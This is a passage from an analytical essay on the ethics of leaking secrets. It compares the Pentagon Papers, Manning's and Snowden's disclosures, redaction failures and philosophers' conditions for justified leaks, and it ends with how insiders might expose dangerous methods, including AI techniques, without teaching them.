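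The leaks also damaged trust. Carr testified that some Afghan villagers stopped helping American forces after the logs named them, and that relations with foreign governments suffered, according to the Associated Press. Germans learned from one cable that an American diplomat considered their foreign minister incompetent, and another cable called their chancellor "not very creative", DW reported. Manning had predicted this sort of embarrassment. Carefully redacting informants' names would not have prevented the embarrassment, because it came from the insults themselves.

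### What a narrower selection might have missed

Some of the most valuable findings were patterns across thousands of documents. Iraq Body Count analysed the Iraq logs and estimated that they listed 15,000 civilian deaths that nobody had publicly recorded. Most occurred in small incidents, and a leaker looking for a scandal could have passed over nearly all of them. Sloboda told the court that ten years later the logs were still the only source for many thousands of violent deaths.

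The Guantánamo files also revealed more as a collection. Andy Worthington, a journalist who helped newspapers interpret them, found that the case for holding most of the prisoners rested on statements by other prisoners, many of whom had been tortured or otherwise coerced, or had lied in return for better treatment. One file might show that a particular accusation was doubtful, but it took hundreds to show how much of the system relied on such accusations.

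Other documents mattered mainly to people who already knew the cases involved, and Manning, an analyst in Baghdad, could hardly have known to pick out all of them. The CIA had seized Khaled el-Masri, who lived in Germany, after mistaking him for someone else. Goetz had investigated the abduction, and he learned from the cables that American officials had pressed Germany not to pursue the CIA staff responsible. El-Masri's lawyers used WikiLeaks material at the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2012 held Macedonia responsible for his torture. Maurizi found similar pressure on Italian politicians over a cleric whom the CIA had kidnapped in Milan. In Pakistan, lawyers challenging American drone strikes used cables that revealed their own government's private support for the strikes.

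These witnesses gave evidence for Assange, so they had a reason to stress the benefits. But their claims are easier to check than the government's claims of harm, because the documents are public.

They also got much of this value without publishing anybody's name. Iraq Body Count had the full Iraq logs on a secure server for about two months before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. *USA v Assange annex 040121* records that the group was interested in only about 40,000 of the 400,000 reports. Goetz and Maurizi had confidential access to cables as WikiLeaks' partners. The lawyers in Pakistan did need published documents, but they needed them to prove what their government had told American diplomats, and a cable with its informants' names removed could have proved that equally well.

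## Did Snowden's use of journalists limit the harm?

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In 2013 he gave journalists tens of thousands of secret documents and let them decide which to publish. The journalists published a tiny share of them, so they exposed far fewer names and operations than a bulk release would have. But they also spread copies across several countries, and nobody has shown publicly whether they all stayed secure.

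The journalists acted as trusted recipients, people who see the full evidence in confidence and report on it publicly. Barton Gellman, who reported for the Washington Post, wrote in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that four of them received archives: himself, the filmmaker Laura Poitras, and the Guardian journalists Glenn Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill. Snowden doubted Gellman at first because he thought the Post would be afraid to publish, according to Michigan Public (2020).

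Electrospaces (2019), a blog about signals intelligence, traces which journalists received which files. On 21 May 2013, Snowden gave Gellman and Poitras the keys to an encrypted archive of more than 50,000 documents, sorted into folders. Poitras copied it for Greenwald before the two flew to Hong Kong, where Snowden gave them more files. He also gave MacAskill a memory stick with tens of thousands of documents from the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ.

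Snowden gave the journalists some guidance. MacAskill recalls in Computer Weekly's *Why only 1% of the Snowden Archive will ever be published* that Snowden wanted stories about mass surveillance, not operations, and opposed publishing the documents en masse, as eventually happened with Manning's cables.

### How many documents?

The largest estimates of how many documents Snowden took come from the US government. The House Intelligence Committee reported in 2016, after a two-year review of the leak, that he had removed about 1.5 million. Cryptome (2013) recorded a Defense Department figure of 1.7 million. Journalists' figures are much smaller, and so are the figures for how many documents were published.

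| What the figure covers | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents Snowden removed | About 1.5 million | House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
| Documents Snowden exposed | 50,000 to 200,000 | Keith Alexander, NSA director, November 2013 |
| Documents in Gellman's archive | More than 50,000 | Gellman |
| Documents the Guardian had seen | About 58,000 | Alan Rusbridger, the paper's editor, December 2013 |
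| Documents the Guardian had published | About 26 | Rusbridger, December 2013 |
| Documents all outlets had published or referred to | Under 0.1% of 1.5 million, so fewer than 1,500 | House Intelligence Committee, August 2016 |

Greenwald called the official figure of 1.5 million documents "pure fabrication". Gellman disputed it by pointing out that the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had said "we assume that he took" every document Snowden could reach, and that Alexander had said the NSA could count only what Snowden touched or might have downloaded. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a count. If it is right, the journalists received only a small part of what Snowden took, and their care could not have protected the rest.

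The share published is also smaller than people often say. Rusbridger told a parliamentary committee that the Guardian had printed less than 1% of the material, according to Mail & Guardian's *Guardian editor tells Parliament Snowden data is secure* (2013). But 26 documents out of 58,000 is less than 0.05%. The total for all outlets later rose well above the House committee's count. By May 2019, The Intercept, a news site that Greenwald and Poitras helped found, had released 2,148 editions of the NSA's internal newsletter alone.

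### The PRISM slides

The journalists' first big decision was about a 41-slide presentation on PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from American internet companies. Snowden asked the Post to guarantee it would publish the full text within 72 hours. He also wanted it to post online a cryptographic key he could use to prove to a foreign embassy that he was the source, according to Talking Points Memo's *Snowden Leaked To WaPo With Series Of Conditions*.

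Gellman replied that the Post would not guarantee what it published or when. The Post asked officials what harm the story might do and published it two weeks later with four slides. The Guardian printed about the same number, according to Mother Jones' *What's Other 37 PRISM Slides* (2013). The Post released four more at the end of June, bringing the number made public to nine, according to Techdirt's *Newly Leaked NSA Slides On PRISM Add To Confusion* (2013).

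Snowden did not leave the decision about this document to the journalists. He wanted the whole presentation published within three days, and his request for the key suggests that he was thinking partly of his own safety. The Post's refusal is the clearest case of an intermediary being more cautious than the source.

The Post also judged the government's requests for itself. Gellman agreed with officials that some details in the slides raised real security concerns, and he left them out. But officials most wanted him to remove the names of the nine companies, which might stop cooperating if their names became public. *Post reporter* (Peterson, 2013) reports that Gellman refused. He argued that if the harm was damage to a company's reputation because people disliked what it was doing, that was the accountability that journalism is supposed to promote. He was separating hazardous information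 from embarrassing information, and officials could not have been relied on to do this for him, because they had asked him to protect both.

With so few slides published, readers could not see the context. The slides described the NSA as collecting directly from the companies' servers, but Facebook and Apple denied giving any agency direct access. The Washington Post suggested in its story that the NSA author might have been imprecise, since another classified report described the arrangement differently. Even the full presentation might not have settled the matter. When the Post released more slides, Techdirt found people drawing opposite conclusions from them.

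### Redactions that failed

In January 2014 the New York Times published an NSA presentation after blacking out an employee's name. The name was still in the electronic file, and it was circulating online within minutes. The file also revealed that the NSA was targeting al-Qaeda's branch in Mosul, Iraq. Techdirt's *New York Times Suffers Redaction Failure, Exposes Name Of NSA Agent* (2014) played down the harm, arguing that the documents dated from 2010 and that nobody would be surprised that the NSA was watching al-Qaeda. But the file also named the smartphone the group had once preferred, which might have hinted at how the NSA was monitoring it.

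Associated Press' *Media sometimes try, fail to keep NSA's secrets* (2014) counted at least eight accidental disclosures by the media, including the names of six NSA employees. Canadian and Brazilian television showed five of the names while filming documents. None of the six appeared to be working undercover, and AP's reporters could not establish that anyone had been harmed, but they did find several of the employees' home addresses.

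Some of the errors were harder to foresee. In one graph, editors removed the number of communications the NSA had intercepted in Italy but left the bar that represented it. Paul Dietrich, a contributor to Cryptome, worked out the number by measuring the bar's height in pixels.

The Guardian published a document that appeared to identify an intelligence target living abroad, and a software engineer in California tried to phone the man to warn him. The newspaper said it had shown the document to American officials beforehand and that they had not advised against publishing it. Consulting officials, even in good faith, can therefore also fail to prevent such a disclosure.

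Vice's *Blame Journalists, Not Snowden, for Redaction Errors in NSA Documents* seems right about the individual mistakes. But a source who gives unredacted files to several newsrooms relies on the least careful of them, and Snowden could have removed junior employees' names from at least some of the documents himself.

### Where the copies went

Greenwald and Poitras agreed that only they would ever hold the full set of files, and that they would give other outlets files for one story at a time. But others had complete copies from the start. Snowden had mailed encrypted backups to four people on 10 May 2013, before he left Hawaii. Greenwald said the people holding the backups did not have the passwords.

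The partial copies also multiplied. When the British government threatened the Guardian, the paper gave its files to the New York Times and to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, because US law protects publishers more strongly. In July 2013 Guardian staff destroyed the paper's computers while GCHQ technicians watched, but this could not contain the files because others already had copies. Rusbridger told MPs that different organisations held the files on four continents (ITV News, 2013).

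The journalists' precautions varied. Gellman's team removed the wireless hardware from its laptops and kept them in a safe bolted to the floor of a windowless room, and only Gellman had all four credentials needed to open the archive. Greenwald appeared on Brazilian television with some of the files visible on his laptop screen.

Even Gellman's defences may not have been enough. In *Excerpts from Dark Mirror* (Gellman, 2020), he describes his iPad going blank and then filling with scrolling text, as if someone were tampering with its operating system. Richard Ledgett, who led the NSA's inquiry into the leaks, later told him to assume that somebody had got past his defences (Schneier, 2020, *Bart Gellman on Snowden*). This was only Ledgett's opinion, and he had reason to stress the danger. Still, foreign intelligence services had strong incentives to try, and a successful theft would probably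 leave no public trace.

### Stories about foreign intelligence

Snowden's aim was to expose mass surveillance, but the journalists also published stories about ordinary spying. According to WFDD's *Reporter Had to Decide If Snowden Leaks Were the Real Thing*, Gellman reported on American cyber-operations against Iran, Russia, China and North Korea, and on the secret intelligence budget. The Guardian reported that Australia had spied on Indonesia's president. A critic writing for OODA Loop, a security news site, thought that story had damaged relations so badly that it might lead to a military clash at sea. No clash followed, but the story did not inform Americans about surveillance of their own phone calls.

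A defender of the story about Australia spying on Indonesia could reply that Indonesians also have an interest in knowing who spies on their government. That may justify printing the story, but Snowden gave a different justification for the leak. MacAskill says the Guardian kept to Snowden's wish to avoid operational matters, but the Australian story shows how loosely people can apply such a rule.

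Some of the later stories were less risky because the documents were old. The Intercept's *Iraqi Insurgents Stymied the NSA and Other Highlights from 263 Internal Agency Documents* (2016) revealed that insurgents in Iraq and fighters in Afghanistan had surprised the NSA by using high-powered cordless phones. Most of the documents dated from 2003, thirteen years earlier.

### The dispute over damage

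The House Intelligence Committee concluded that Snowden had done "tremendous damage" and that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with privacy. Its most serious claims concern the military. Its published highlights cite a Defense Department review that found 13 high-risk issues, eight of them related to a military capability whose name is redacted. The committee says American troops would face greater risk in a future conflict if Russia or China had the information.

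That "if" matters because the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents to find the greatest damage possible, without knowing which of them any adversary had. The intelligence agencies assessed only the documents that the media had disclosed. The committee said that even this limited assessment showed massive damage, but censors blacked out nearly all of its examples. The released version of an earlier Pentagon assessment called the scope of the compromised knowledge "staggering" but also lacked specifics, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon report calls Snowden leak 'staggering' but lacks specifics*.

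The committee's methods also drew criticism. To avoid interfering with a possible trial, its staff did not interview Snowden, his supervisors or his co-workers. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues, according to the executive summary reproduced in Atkinson's *Congressional Snowden Report* (2016). Marcy Wheeler, who writes about surveillance law, attacked the sourcing line by line in emptywheel's *Working Thread*.

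Gellman accused the committee of plain errors. The committee said that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen state records showing that he passed the test in 2004 and received one. The committee replied in a footnote that Snowden had written in 2006 that he had no diploma. The records suggest that the committee was careless with claims that made Snowden look bad, but this dispute doesn't show how much damage the leak did.

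Gellman had a stake in the argument because his own stories were part of what the committee condemned. He accepted that the leak had done some damage, but questioned what should count. After he and a colleague reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, the companies encrypted those links. The committee counted the NSA's loss of a source of intelligence, but not the fact that millions of people gained some privacy.

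In Britain, the Guardian and the government contradicted each other about the harm, and neither gave the public evidence to check. Rusbridger told MPs that senior officials in London and Washington had told the paper it had caused "no damage", according to BBC News' *Only 1% of Snowden files published*. A government spokesman said the same day that publication had damaged national security, and the heads of the intelligence services had already told Parliament that it had helped Britain's enemies, SecurityWeek reported.

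The benefits are easier to check, because courts and an official board examined the programmes. Earlier in 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency was monitoring them, as the Sun Journal noted. The leak supplied that proof for phone records. In December 2013 Judge Richard Leon ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of these records was probably unconstitutional and called it "almost Orwellian", according to a document published by the Alaska Legislature. Another federal judge upheld the programme days later, but in May 2015 an appeals court overturned that decision, holding that Congress had never authorised such collection. Congress voted to end it the following month.

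The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reached a similar view in January 2014. A majority of its members found that the phone records programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board could not identify one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In July 2014, by contrast, it found that the core of PRISM was lawful and valuable, though it thought some aspects of the wider surveillance under the same law came close to being unreasonable under the Constitution.

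These findings support disclosing the phone records programme far more strongly than they support the other disclosures. The Guardian's first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed the programme using a single secret court order to the telephone company Verizon. If Snowden had given journalists only that order and a few dozen supporting documents, most of the legal consequences would probably have been the same. The rest of the archive led to other stories of public interest, but it also created nearly all the risk.

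### What happened to the archive

Interest faded long before the journalists ran out of material. MacAskill says that each new Guardian story attracted fewer readers, and that editors feared weakening the effect of the early ones. The Daily Beast's *The Intercept Shuts Down Access to Snowden Trove* reported that in March 2019 First Look Media, The Intercept's owner, closed access to the archive and laid off several of the researchers who maintained it. The company said it had other priorities and that the documents had aged. In a memo to the board, *The Intercept's Decision to Close Snowden Archive* (2019), Poitras objected that keeping the archive open cost about $400,000 a year, or 1.5% of the budget. No one consulted Snowden, who learned of the decision from the news.

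Gellman said in 2020 that he had put his copy in "cold storage". He said the remaining material was technical, repetitive, or information he thought the public should not have, such as the names of operational staff. There is only thin evidence that The Intercept destroyed its copy. The researcher Jacob Appelbaum wrote in a 2022 doctoral thesis that it had reportedly done so, and later said that an insider had told him. MacAskill believed in 2023 that the Guardian's copy was still locked in the New York Times office. He wondered whether a university might take it for historians, but doubted that one could afford to keep it secure.

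### What the journalists could and could not do

The journalists provided a second opinion on what to publish and also brought in expertise. MacAskill found the files full of codewords and jargon, unlike the diplomatic cables, which most people could read. Greenwald asked Bruce Schneier, a security expert, to fly to Rio de Janeiro in August 2013 and go through the more technical documents (Schneier, 2023, *Snowden Ten Years Later*). Someone without that training might miss an important document, or print a technical detail without realising what it revealed. An outside evaluator reading an AI company's records would need similar training.

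The journalists could also talk to the government, which Snowden could hardly do without exposing himself. According to Poynter, Rusbridger said the Guardian had been in contact with government and agency sources about 100 times. In those conversations, officials could point out dangers that an outsider could not see, and editors could reject requests meant only to avoid embarrassment.

However, intermediaries can disagree about what to withhold, and when several groups hold the same files, the one most willing to publish decides what becomes public. In September 2013 the Guardian, the New York Times and ProPublica reported that the NSA had compromised widely used encryption, and they redacted some of the supporting documents. More than two years later, The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) returned to one of those redactions and reported that the NSA had targeted the two leading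 encryption chips.

The journalists could not read everything either. Duns reports in *Some thoughts on the reporting of PRISM* that Greenwald said Snowden had "read over every single one" of the documents. Reading 50,000 documents at one minute each would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. That is conceivable, but it leaves little time to think about any of them. At the same rate, the House committee's figure of 1.5 million would take twelve years. Gellman's book also mentions a separate container of possibly even more sensitive files that Snowden had not had time to organise. Snowden later destroyed the key to it.

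Appelbaum's thesis showed what hurried or selective reading can miss. It disclosed that the NSA had listed the chipmaker Cavium as a successful example of a supplier whose processors it had "enabled" for surveillance. Cavium said it did not build back doors for any government. When Computer Weekly asked MacAskill about this and two other findings in 2023, he did not recall seeing them. He thought reporters might have overlooked them among so many documents, or that they might have been in the part of the archive only Greenwald and Poitras had.

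## When is a leak careful enough to be justified?

Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden all tried to limit the harm their leaks might do, and all three lost some control over the material.

| | Ellsberg (1971) | Manning (2010) | Snowden (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the source had read | The whole study | Many war reports and nearly all the cables on Iraq, but far from everything | Every document, according to Greenwald, though there were over 50,000 |
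| What the source withheld | Four volumes on peace talks, from the newspapers; cable codes, from the Post | Nothing known from the main sets | One container of unsorted files, whose key he later destroyed |
| Who chose what to publish | Newspaper editors and Senator Gravel | WikiLeaks and its media partners, until the full cables escaped | Journalists at several outlets |
| How containment failed | Two recipients broke his conditions and passed on or made copies | A book printed the password to a file that had spread online | Redactions failed, and copies spread across four continents |
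| Harm on the public record | None confirmed | No confirmed deaths; over 900 Afghans named; officials say they relocated people | Six NSA employees named; officials claim grave military damage but have censored the examples |

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015) that the lack of confirmed deaths does not settle how much harm the leaks did, because the people who would know have reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence agency has little incentive to announce that a particular story caused it to miss a particular plot, and its adversaries are unlikely to admit that it had been outwitting them. A leaker also has to act before anyone knows the results. Most philosophers who write about leaks therefore ask what precautions the leaker took.

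### What philosophers ask of a leaker

Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) sets five conditions for breaking the law to disclose a state secret. Aftergood's review (2014) quotes them in full. The disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, not threaten public safety disproportionately, and be as small in scope and scale as possible. The leaker must act publicly, though Sagar allows anonymity when the wrongdoing is gross, as with the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

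Sagar bases these limits on the leaker's lack of authority. Nobody elected Manning or Snowden to decide what should be secret, yet other citizens bear the risk if a leaker judges badly. In his 2015 essay, he concludes that a leaker should use the "least drastic means", making public only what overseers and citizens need to do their constitutional jobs. According to a critical review in Inside Story, this also means trying internal channels before going to the legislature or the press.

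In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas proposes similar conditions for a different reason. She calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" and considers it presumptively wrong in a democracy, because citizens have collectively decided who may hold power over such secrets. A leak can still be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or a policy that the public ought to debate, if lawful routes have failed or would be useless, and if the leaker takes serious precautions against harm, including choosing the recipients carefully and editing the documents. Delmas does not treat these conditions as a strict checklist, so a leaker who falls short on one may still be justified overall.

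By this standard, Delmas finds Snowden's work with professional journalists "quite exemplary". She thinks Manning should have sorted and edited the cables, and that failing to do so weakens Manning's justification without necessarily defeating it. Delmas writes that WikiLeaks dumped 750,000 unedited documents online, but WikiLeaks filtered the Iraq logs, which made up more than half of the total. Her praise for Snowden rests mainly on what the newspapers printed. She also says a leaker must keep the documents away from foreign spies, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether Snowden did.

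The just war theorist Michael Walzer thinks that only a whistleblower's fellow citizens can judge the act, and only afterwards. His *Just and Unjust Leaks* still sets conditions in advance. Whistleblowers should first try to persuade their superiors, then act openly, and give documents only to people whose later conduct they can be reasonably confident about. Walzer approves of Snowden's choice of the Guardian and the Washington Post but not of the South China Morning Post, which Snowden had no reason to think was committed to American democracy. He thinks Manning was wrong to choose WikiLeaks because its directors had partisan and personal aims.

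Walzer also asks whether a whistleblower is "a good worrier". Officials have analysts to reduce their uncertainty and colleagues to watch them, while a whistleblower usually decides alone.

Some philosophers defend Snowden as a civil disobedient, someone who openly breaks the law to change law or policy. In *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015), William Scheuerman argues that Snowden showed the respect for law that Martin Luther King demanded of protesters, because he made a detailed case that the NSA's programmes were illegal. Older accounts also require the protester to accept punishment, which Snowden avoided by going abroad. Aftergood thought Snowden's flight was arguably a deeper breach of faith than breaking his secrecy agreement. Kimberley Brownlee, whose work Delmas summarises, rejects the requirement, arguing that the state ought not to punish someone who was morally justified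 in exercising a right to disobey.

This debate gives a leaker little help in deciding which documents to publish, since a person can bravely accept prison for publishing a file that should have stayed secret. Scheuerman answers Sagar's argument that the NSA's programmes were lawful, but does not address Sagar's complaint that Snowden disclosed more than he needed to.

In *Leaks and the Limits of Press Freedom*, the philosopher Eric Boot (2019) asks when a newspaper should print a leak. He compares how publication and continued secrecy would affect interests that everyone shares as a member of the public, including basic rights, accountable government and national security. A true story can fail this test. After news reports revealed in 2013 that the United States had intercepted messages between two al-Qaeda leaders, analysts saw terrorists sharply reduce their use of a major channel that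 American agencies had been monitoring.

Boot concludes that the Snowden stories pass, because they led to court rulings and reform while the damage to security seems to have been limited and temporary. His evidence about the damage is thin. He notes that Congress renewed the main foreign surveillance law in January 2018, but lawmakers might well renew a programme that had become less effective but was still worth having.

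Even people applying the same test can reach opposite verdicts. Aftergood thought Snowden had met most or all of Sagar's five conditions. Sagar thought Snowden had no evidence of abuse, since all three branches of government had approved the programmes. He also objected that Snowden had exposed far too much, including the NSA's use of back doors in common hardware and software. He further objected that Snowden and Greenwald had tried to rush stories out without hearing the government's objections.

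The facts support Sagar only in part. A month before his essay appeared, an appeals court ruled against the phone records programme. Snowden did press for speed, but the Post and the Guardian both consulted officials. Sagar's complaint about quantity is harder to answer, because a few dozen documents would have been enough to expose the phone records programme. Much of the disagreement comes from some people judging the leak by its best document and others by the whole archive.

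### Does the duty fall on the source or the publisher?

Sagar gives the source and the publisher separate duties. The source should limit what they disclose, and the publisher should approach the government before printing anything. Officials can then argue against publication, or protect unconnected missions that rely on the same method and that a reporter could not know about. Delmas places the duty on the source, who can meet part of it by choosing careful journalists.

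The law has mostly punished sources rather than journalists. In a 2013 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a former official complained that people with security clearances risk their careers over secret documents while the reporters who goad them into leaking have little to lose. Boot defends part of this difference, arguing that officials promised to keep secrets and journalists did not. The source may therefore have done an additional wrong by breaking a promise, but that does not excuse a journalist who prints an informant's name.

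A source has practical reasons to leave much of the checking to others. *In the Name of Security* puts the Pentagon Papers at about 2.5 million words and the Afghan and Iraq war logs at about 300 million. At 250 words a minute, reading the Pentagon Papers would take about 170 hours, while the war logs would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. Boot's model of good practice is the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which shared them with an international consortium. The consortium analysed them with journalists from more than 100 media organisations in 76 countries.

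But a source chooses only the first recipient. Walzer lists the New York Times among the papers Snowden chose, but the Times got its files from the Guardian. The unredacted cables exposed the informants, whoever was to blame for the release. American prosecutors blamed Assange, but RSF's *“Day X” hearing concludes with no immediate decision* points out that others had published the cables before WikiLeaks did.

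The source and the publisher both have a duty to keep hazardous information from spreading, but they can do different things to meet it. Ellsberg and the New York Times each withheld some material in 1971, according to ABA Journal's *Floyd Abrams on WikiLeaks*. A publisher can control what its readers see and can consult people the source cannot safely approach. Only the source can keep a page from every recipient, which matters most when the page would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

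### Was Ellsberg the "good" leaker?

Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the New York Times in the Pentagon Papers case, presented Ellsberg as a model of restraint in the Wall Street Journal in December 2010. He wrote that Ellsberg had released 43 volumes but kept the four on diplomacy confidential (reprinted in Outside the Beltway's *Wikileaks, The Pentagon Papers, And The First Amendment*). He thought Assange would have published those four as well. He also argued that the Pentagon Papers dealt with a "discrete topic", the government's growing duplicity over Vietnam (quoted in Washington Examiner's *Floyd Abrams Takes on WikiLeaks*). Slate called Abrams's article "wacky", and emptywheel's *Floyd Abrams’ Abuse of Power* (2010) attacked its logic.

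Abrams's criticism of WikiLeaks was premature, because WikiLeaks was still releasing edited cables in small batches. Its full release, which was much closer to what he had feared, came eight months later. But Abrams was comparing a source, Ellsberg, with a publisher. Ellsberg's counterpart was Manning, who had no part in the decision to release the unredacted cables. Ellsberg still compares favourably with her on one important point, because he had read everything he leaked and she had not.

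Ellsberg rejected the contrast between the Pentagon Papers and WikiLeaks. He testified for Assange in London in September 2020 that WikiLeaks had shown Americans how their government had misled them about Iraq and Afghanistan, as the Pentagon Papers had about Vietnam (Taipei Times, 2020). The prosecution's lawyer, James Lewis, quoted Abrams's article to him and said that the publishing charges covered only documents that named people at risk. Ellsberg replied that Assange also faced charges for obtaining and keeping other documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Assange revelations among most important in US history says Daniel Ellsberg*.

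Ellsberg said he had withheld the four volumes so that the government could not blame failed talks on their release, and that protecting names had nothing to do with it. He complained that people who had long ignored or defamed him had begun to praise him as "a foil" for Manning and Assange (World Socialist Web Site (2020)).

He also testified that he had not removed the names of any informants or covert CIA agents, Consortium News reported. He feared that critics would use any cuts to cast doubt on the rest. River Cities' Reader noted that a later law, the Intelligence Identities Protection Act, could have been used to prosecute him for naming one officer.

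This testimony is evidence against the view that Ellsberg carefully removed names, though he did cut message codes from the Post's copies. It does not show that leaving names in was wise. The one clandestine officer known to have been named had already left the CIA, but naming someone still in the field could have had much worse consequences.

Malcolm Gladwell drew a similar contrast between Ellsberg and Snowden in the New Yorker. He concluded that Snowden deserved less respect, according to EFF, a digital rights group that disagreed sharply. He illustrated the argument with an imaginary whistleblower, Daniel Snowberg, who had a doctorate in international relations. Ellsberg did have expertise, since he was one of the 36 people who wrote the Pentagon study (Columbia Magazine). But he could use it because the study was a single history, completed in January 1969, more than two years before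 the newspapers published it. A doctorate would not have given Snowden time to consider 50,000 documents on current operations with the same care.

Ellsberg also defended Snowden, who had been compared unfavourably with him for fleeing the country. In a 2013 Washington Post article, Ellsberg rejected the comparison, arguing that America had been a different country when he stayed to stand trial.

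Abrams and Gladwell are right that Ellsberg released less material that could hurt people, but he also had an easier task. The Pentagon had already gathered its evidence of deception into one study, so he could leave out four volumes and still make his case. Nobody had compiled such a study for Iraq, and a selection as narrow as Ellsberg's would have lost the count of previously unrecorded civilian deaths.

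### When the secret is a method anyone can copy

Most of these conditions assume that a leak endangers particular people or operations. Delmas tells leakers to edit out names when "identifiable, innocent persons" are at risk. Officials could list the people named in Manning's documents and try to protect them, but nobody could list the people endangered by a leaked recipe for a pathogen.

Publishing a technique for training a dangerous AI model would let more people use it without making it any less effective. Sagar comes closest to this problem when he objects to the exposure of the NSA's methods. But a surveillance method usually works best when its targets don't know about it, so publication weakens it. Google and Yahoo, for example, encrypted the links that the NSA had been tapping once the tapping was exposed.

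Publishing a security flaw lets the owner repair it, but also lets attackers exploit it in the meantime. The review group that President Obama appointed after Snowden's leak recommended that the government normally disclose the flaws it knew of in widely used software. According to Sagar, the group allowed brief exceptions for priority intelligence work.

The duty to minimise harm becomes stricter in practice for a copyable method, even if the principle stays the same. The possible harm has no obvious upper limit, and there are no identifiable people who could be moved to safety afterwards. Delay may not help either, because a method may become easier to use as equipment gets cheaper, whereas Ellsberg's negotiating volumes became safer to release once the war ended. Walzer's judgement after the fact is also less useful, because someone might copy the method years later in another country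 without anyone tracing it to the leak.

Reasonable confidence that a newspaper will be careful may be too low a standard for leaking hazardous information. Even well-meaning recipients broke Ellsberg's conditions and made mistakes with Snowden's files. An editor who accidentally publishes an employee's name can warn the employee, but may have no similar way to limit the harm after publishing hazardous information.

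Sagar requires clear and convincing evidence but wants the public to receive only what it needs, so a careful leaker could meet his conditions. Boot makes a related point about governments, citing political scientist Dennis Thompson's idea of "partial secrecy", in which officials disclose a policy's outline but keep its details hidden. An AI insider could likewise reveal that a company had used a technique its own staff considered unsafe, without describing the technique.

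Publishing only the outline of a danger, without the evidence, has two drawbacks. Sometimes the general idea is dangerous even without the details, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard. The public also has less to check, so a true warning can look much like an unverified allegation. Boot argues that a leak improves accountability only if it is true, and criticises BuzzFeed for publishing a dossier of unverified allegations about Donald Trump.

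A strict rule about methods could also help organisations hide misconduct. Between 1996 and 2012, a US government appeals panel overturned agencies' classification decisions fully in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly in another 41%, according to Aftergood. People probably appealed against the more doubtful decisions, so these figures may not be typical of all secrets. Even so, a leaker should probably judge a page by what a stranger could do with it and give little weight to its classification label.

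Delmas's presumption against leaking is also weaker for company secrets, because it rests on the authority of a democratic state, and an AI company's power to keep secrets doesn't come from voters. An employee's promise of confidentiality is still a reason not to leak, though Delmas denies that promises always override other duties. The duty to minimise harm applies in full, because it protects the people who might get hurt, regardless of who owns the secret.

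When a leak describes a method that others could copy, more of the duty to remove hazardous details falls on the source. A reporter may not recognise which paragraph of a technical report would let another developer reproduce the result, but an insider who worked on it often will. If several colleagues have the same report, the least cautious one can release it even if the others would not, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

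## How have people exposed dangerous weapons work without teaching it?

Mordechai Vanunu in Israel in 1986 and Vil Mirzayanov in Russia in 1992 were insiders who revealed secret weapons programmes without publishing instructions for making the weapons. Mirzayanov published the weapons' chemical structures sixteen years later, which achieved much less than he had hoped. Both cases resemble AI disclosures more closely than the diplomatic cables do, because part of the secret was a method that others could copy. Officials, journalists and scientists faced similar choices over an official history of the atomic bomb, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb and two papers on bird flu.

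### The Smyth Report

The US government wrote some of the earliest rules for describing a dangerous technology without teaching it. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published an official history of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the atomic bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the history, and President Harry Truman approved its release.

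*The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017) describes two motives for publishing the official account of the atomic bomb project. The scientists who proposed the account thought citizens needed some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to limit what its roughly 500,000 workers could say. They could freely discuss anything in the account, but they risked prosecution if they went further. Smyth, who wrote it, later recalled that security officials thought complete secrecy was impossible with so many people involved, and hoped an official account would prevent unofficial ones.

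Smyth and Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, agreed on criteria for what to include. A piece of information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew and the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs.
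- A team of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The last condition is a rough measure of how much work publication would save a stranger.

These rules excluded most of what made the bomb hard to build. Wellerstein (2012) reports in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* that Groves and his advisers cut the weapon design work, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, but kept the basic nuclear physics. Smyth's report gave two paragraphs to the production site at Hanford, in Washington State, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. Groves also wanted Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit.

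Wellerstein mentions that chemists and metallurgists noticed the omissions and sent Smyth angry letters for years, though Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* suggests that few readers, if any, noticed them. The omissions also influenced later histories, which tended to treat the bomb as the work of physicists. A partial account can therefore mislead the public about what was difficult or dangerous, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

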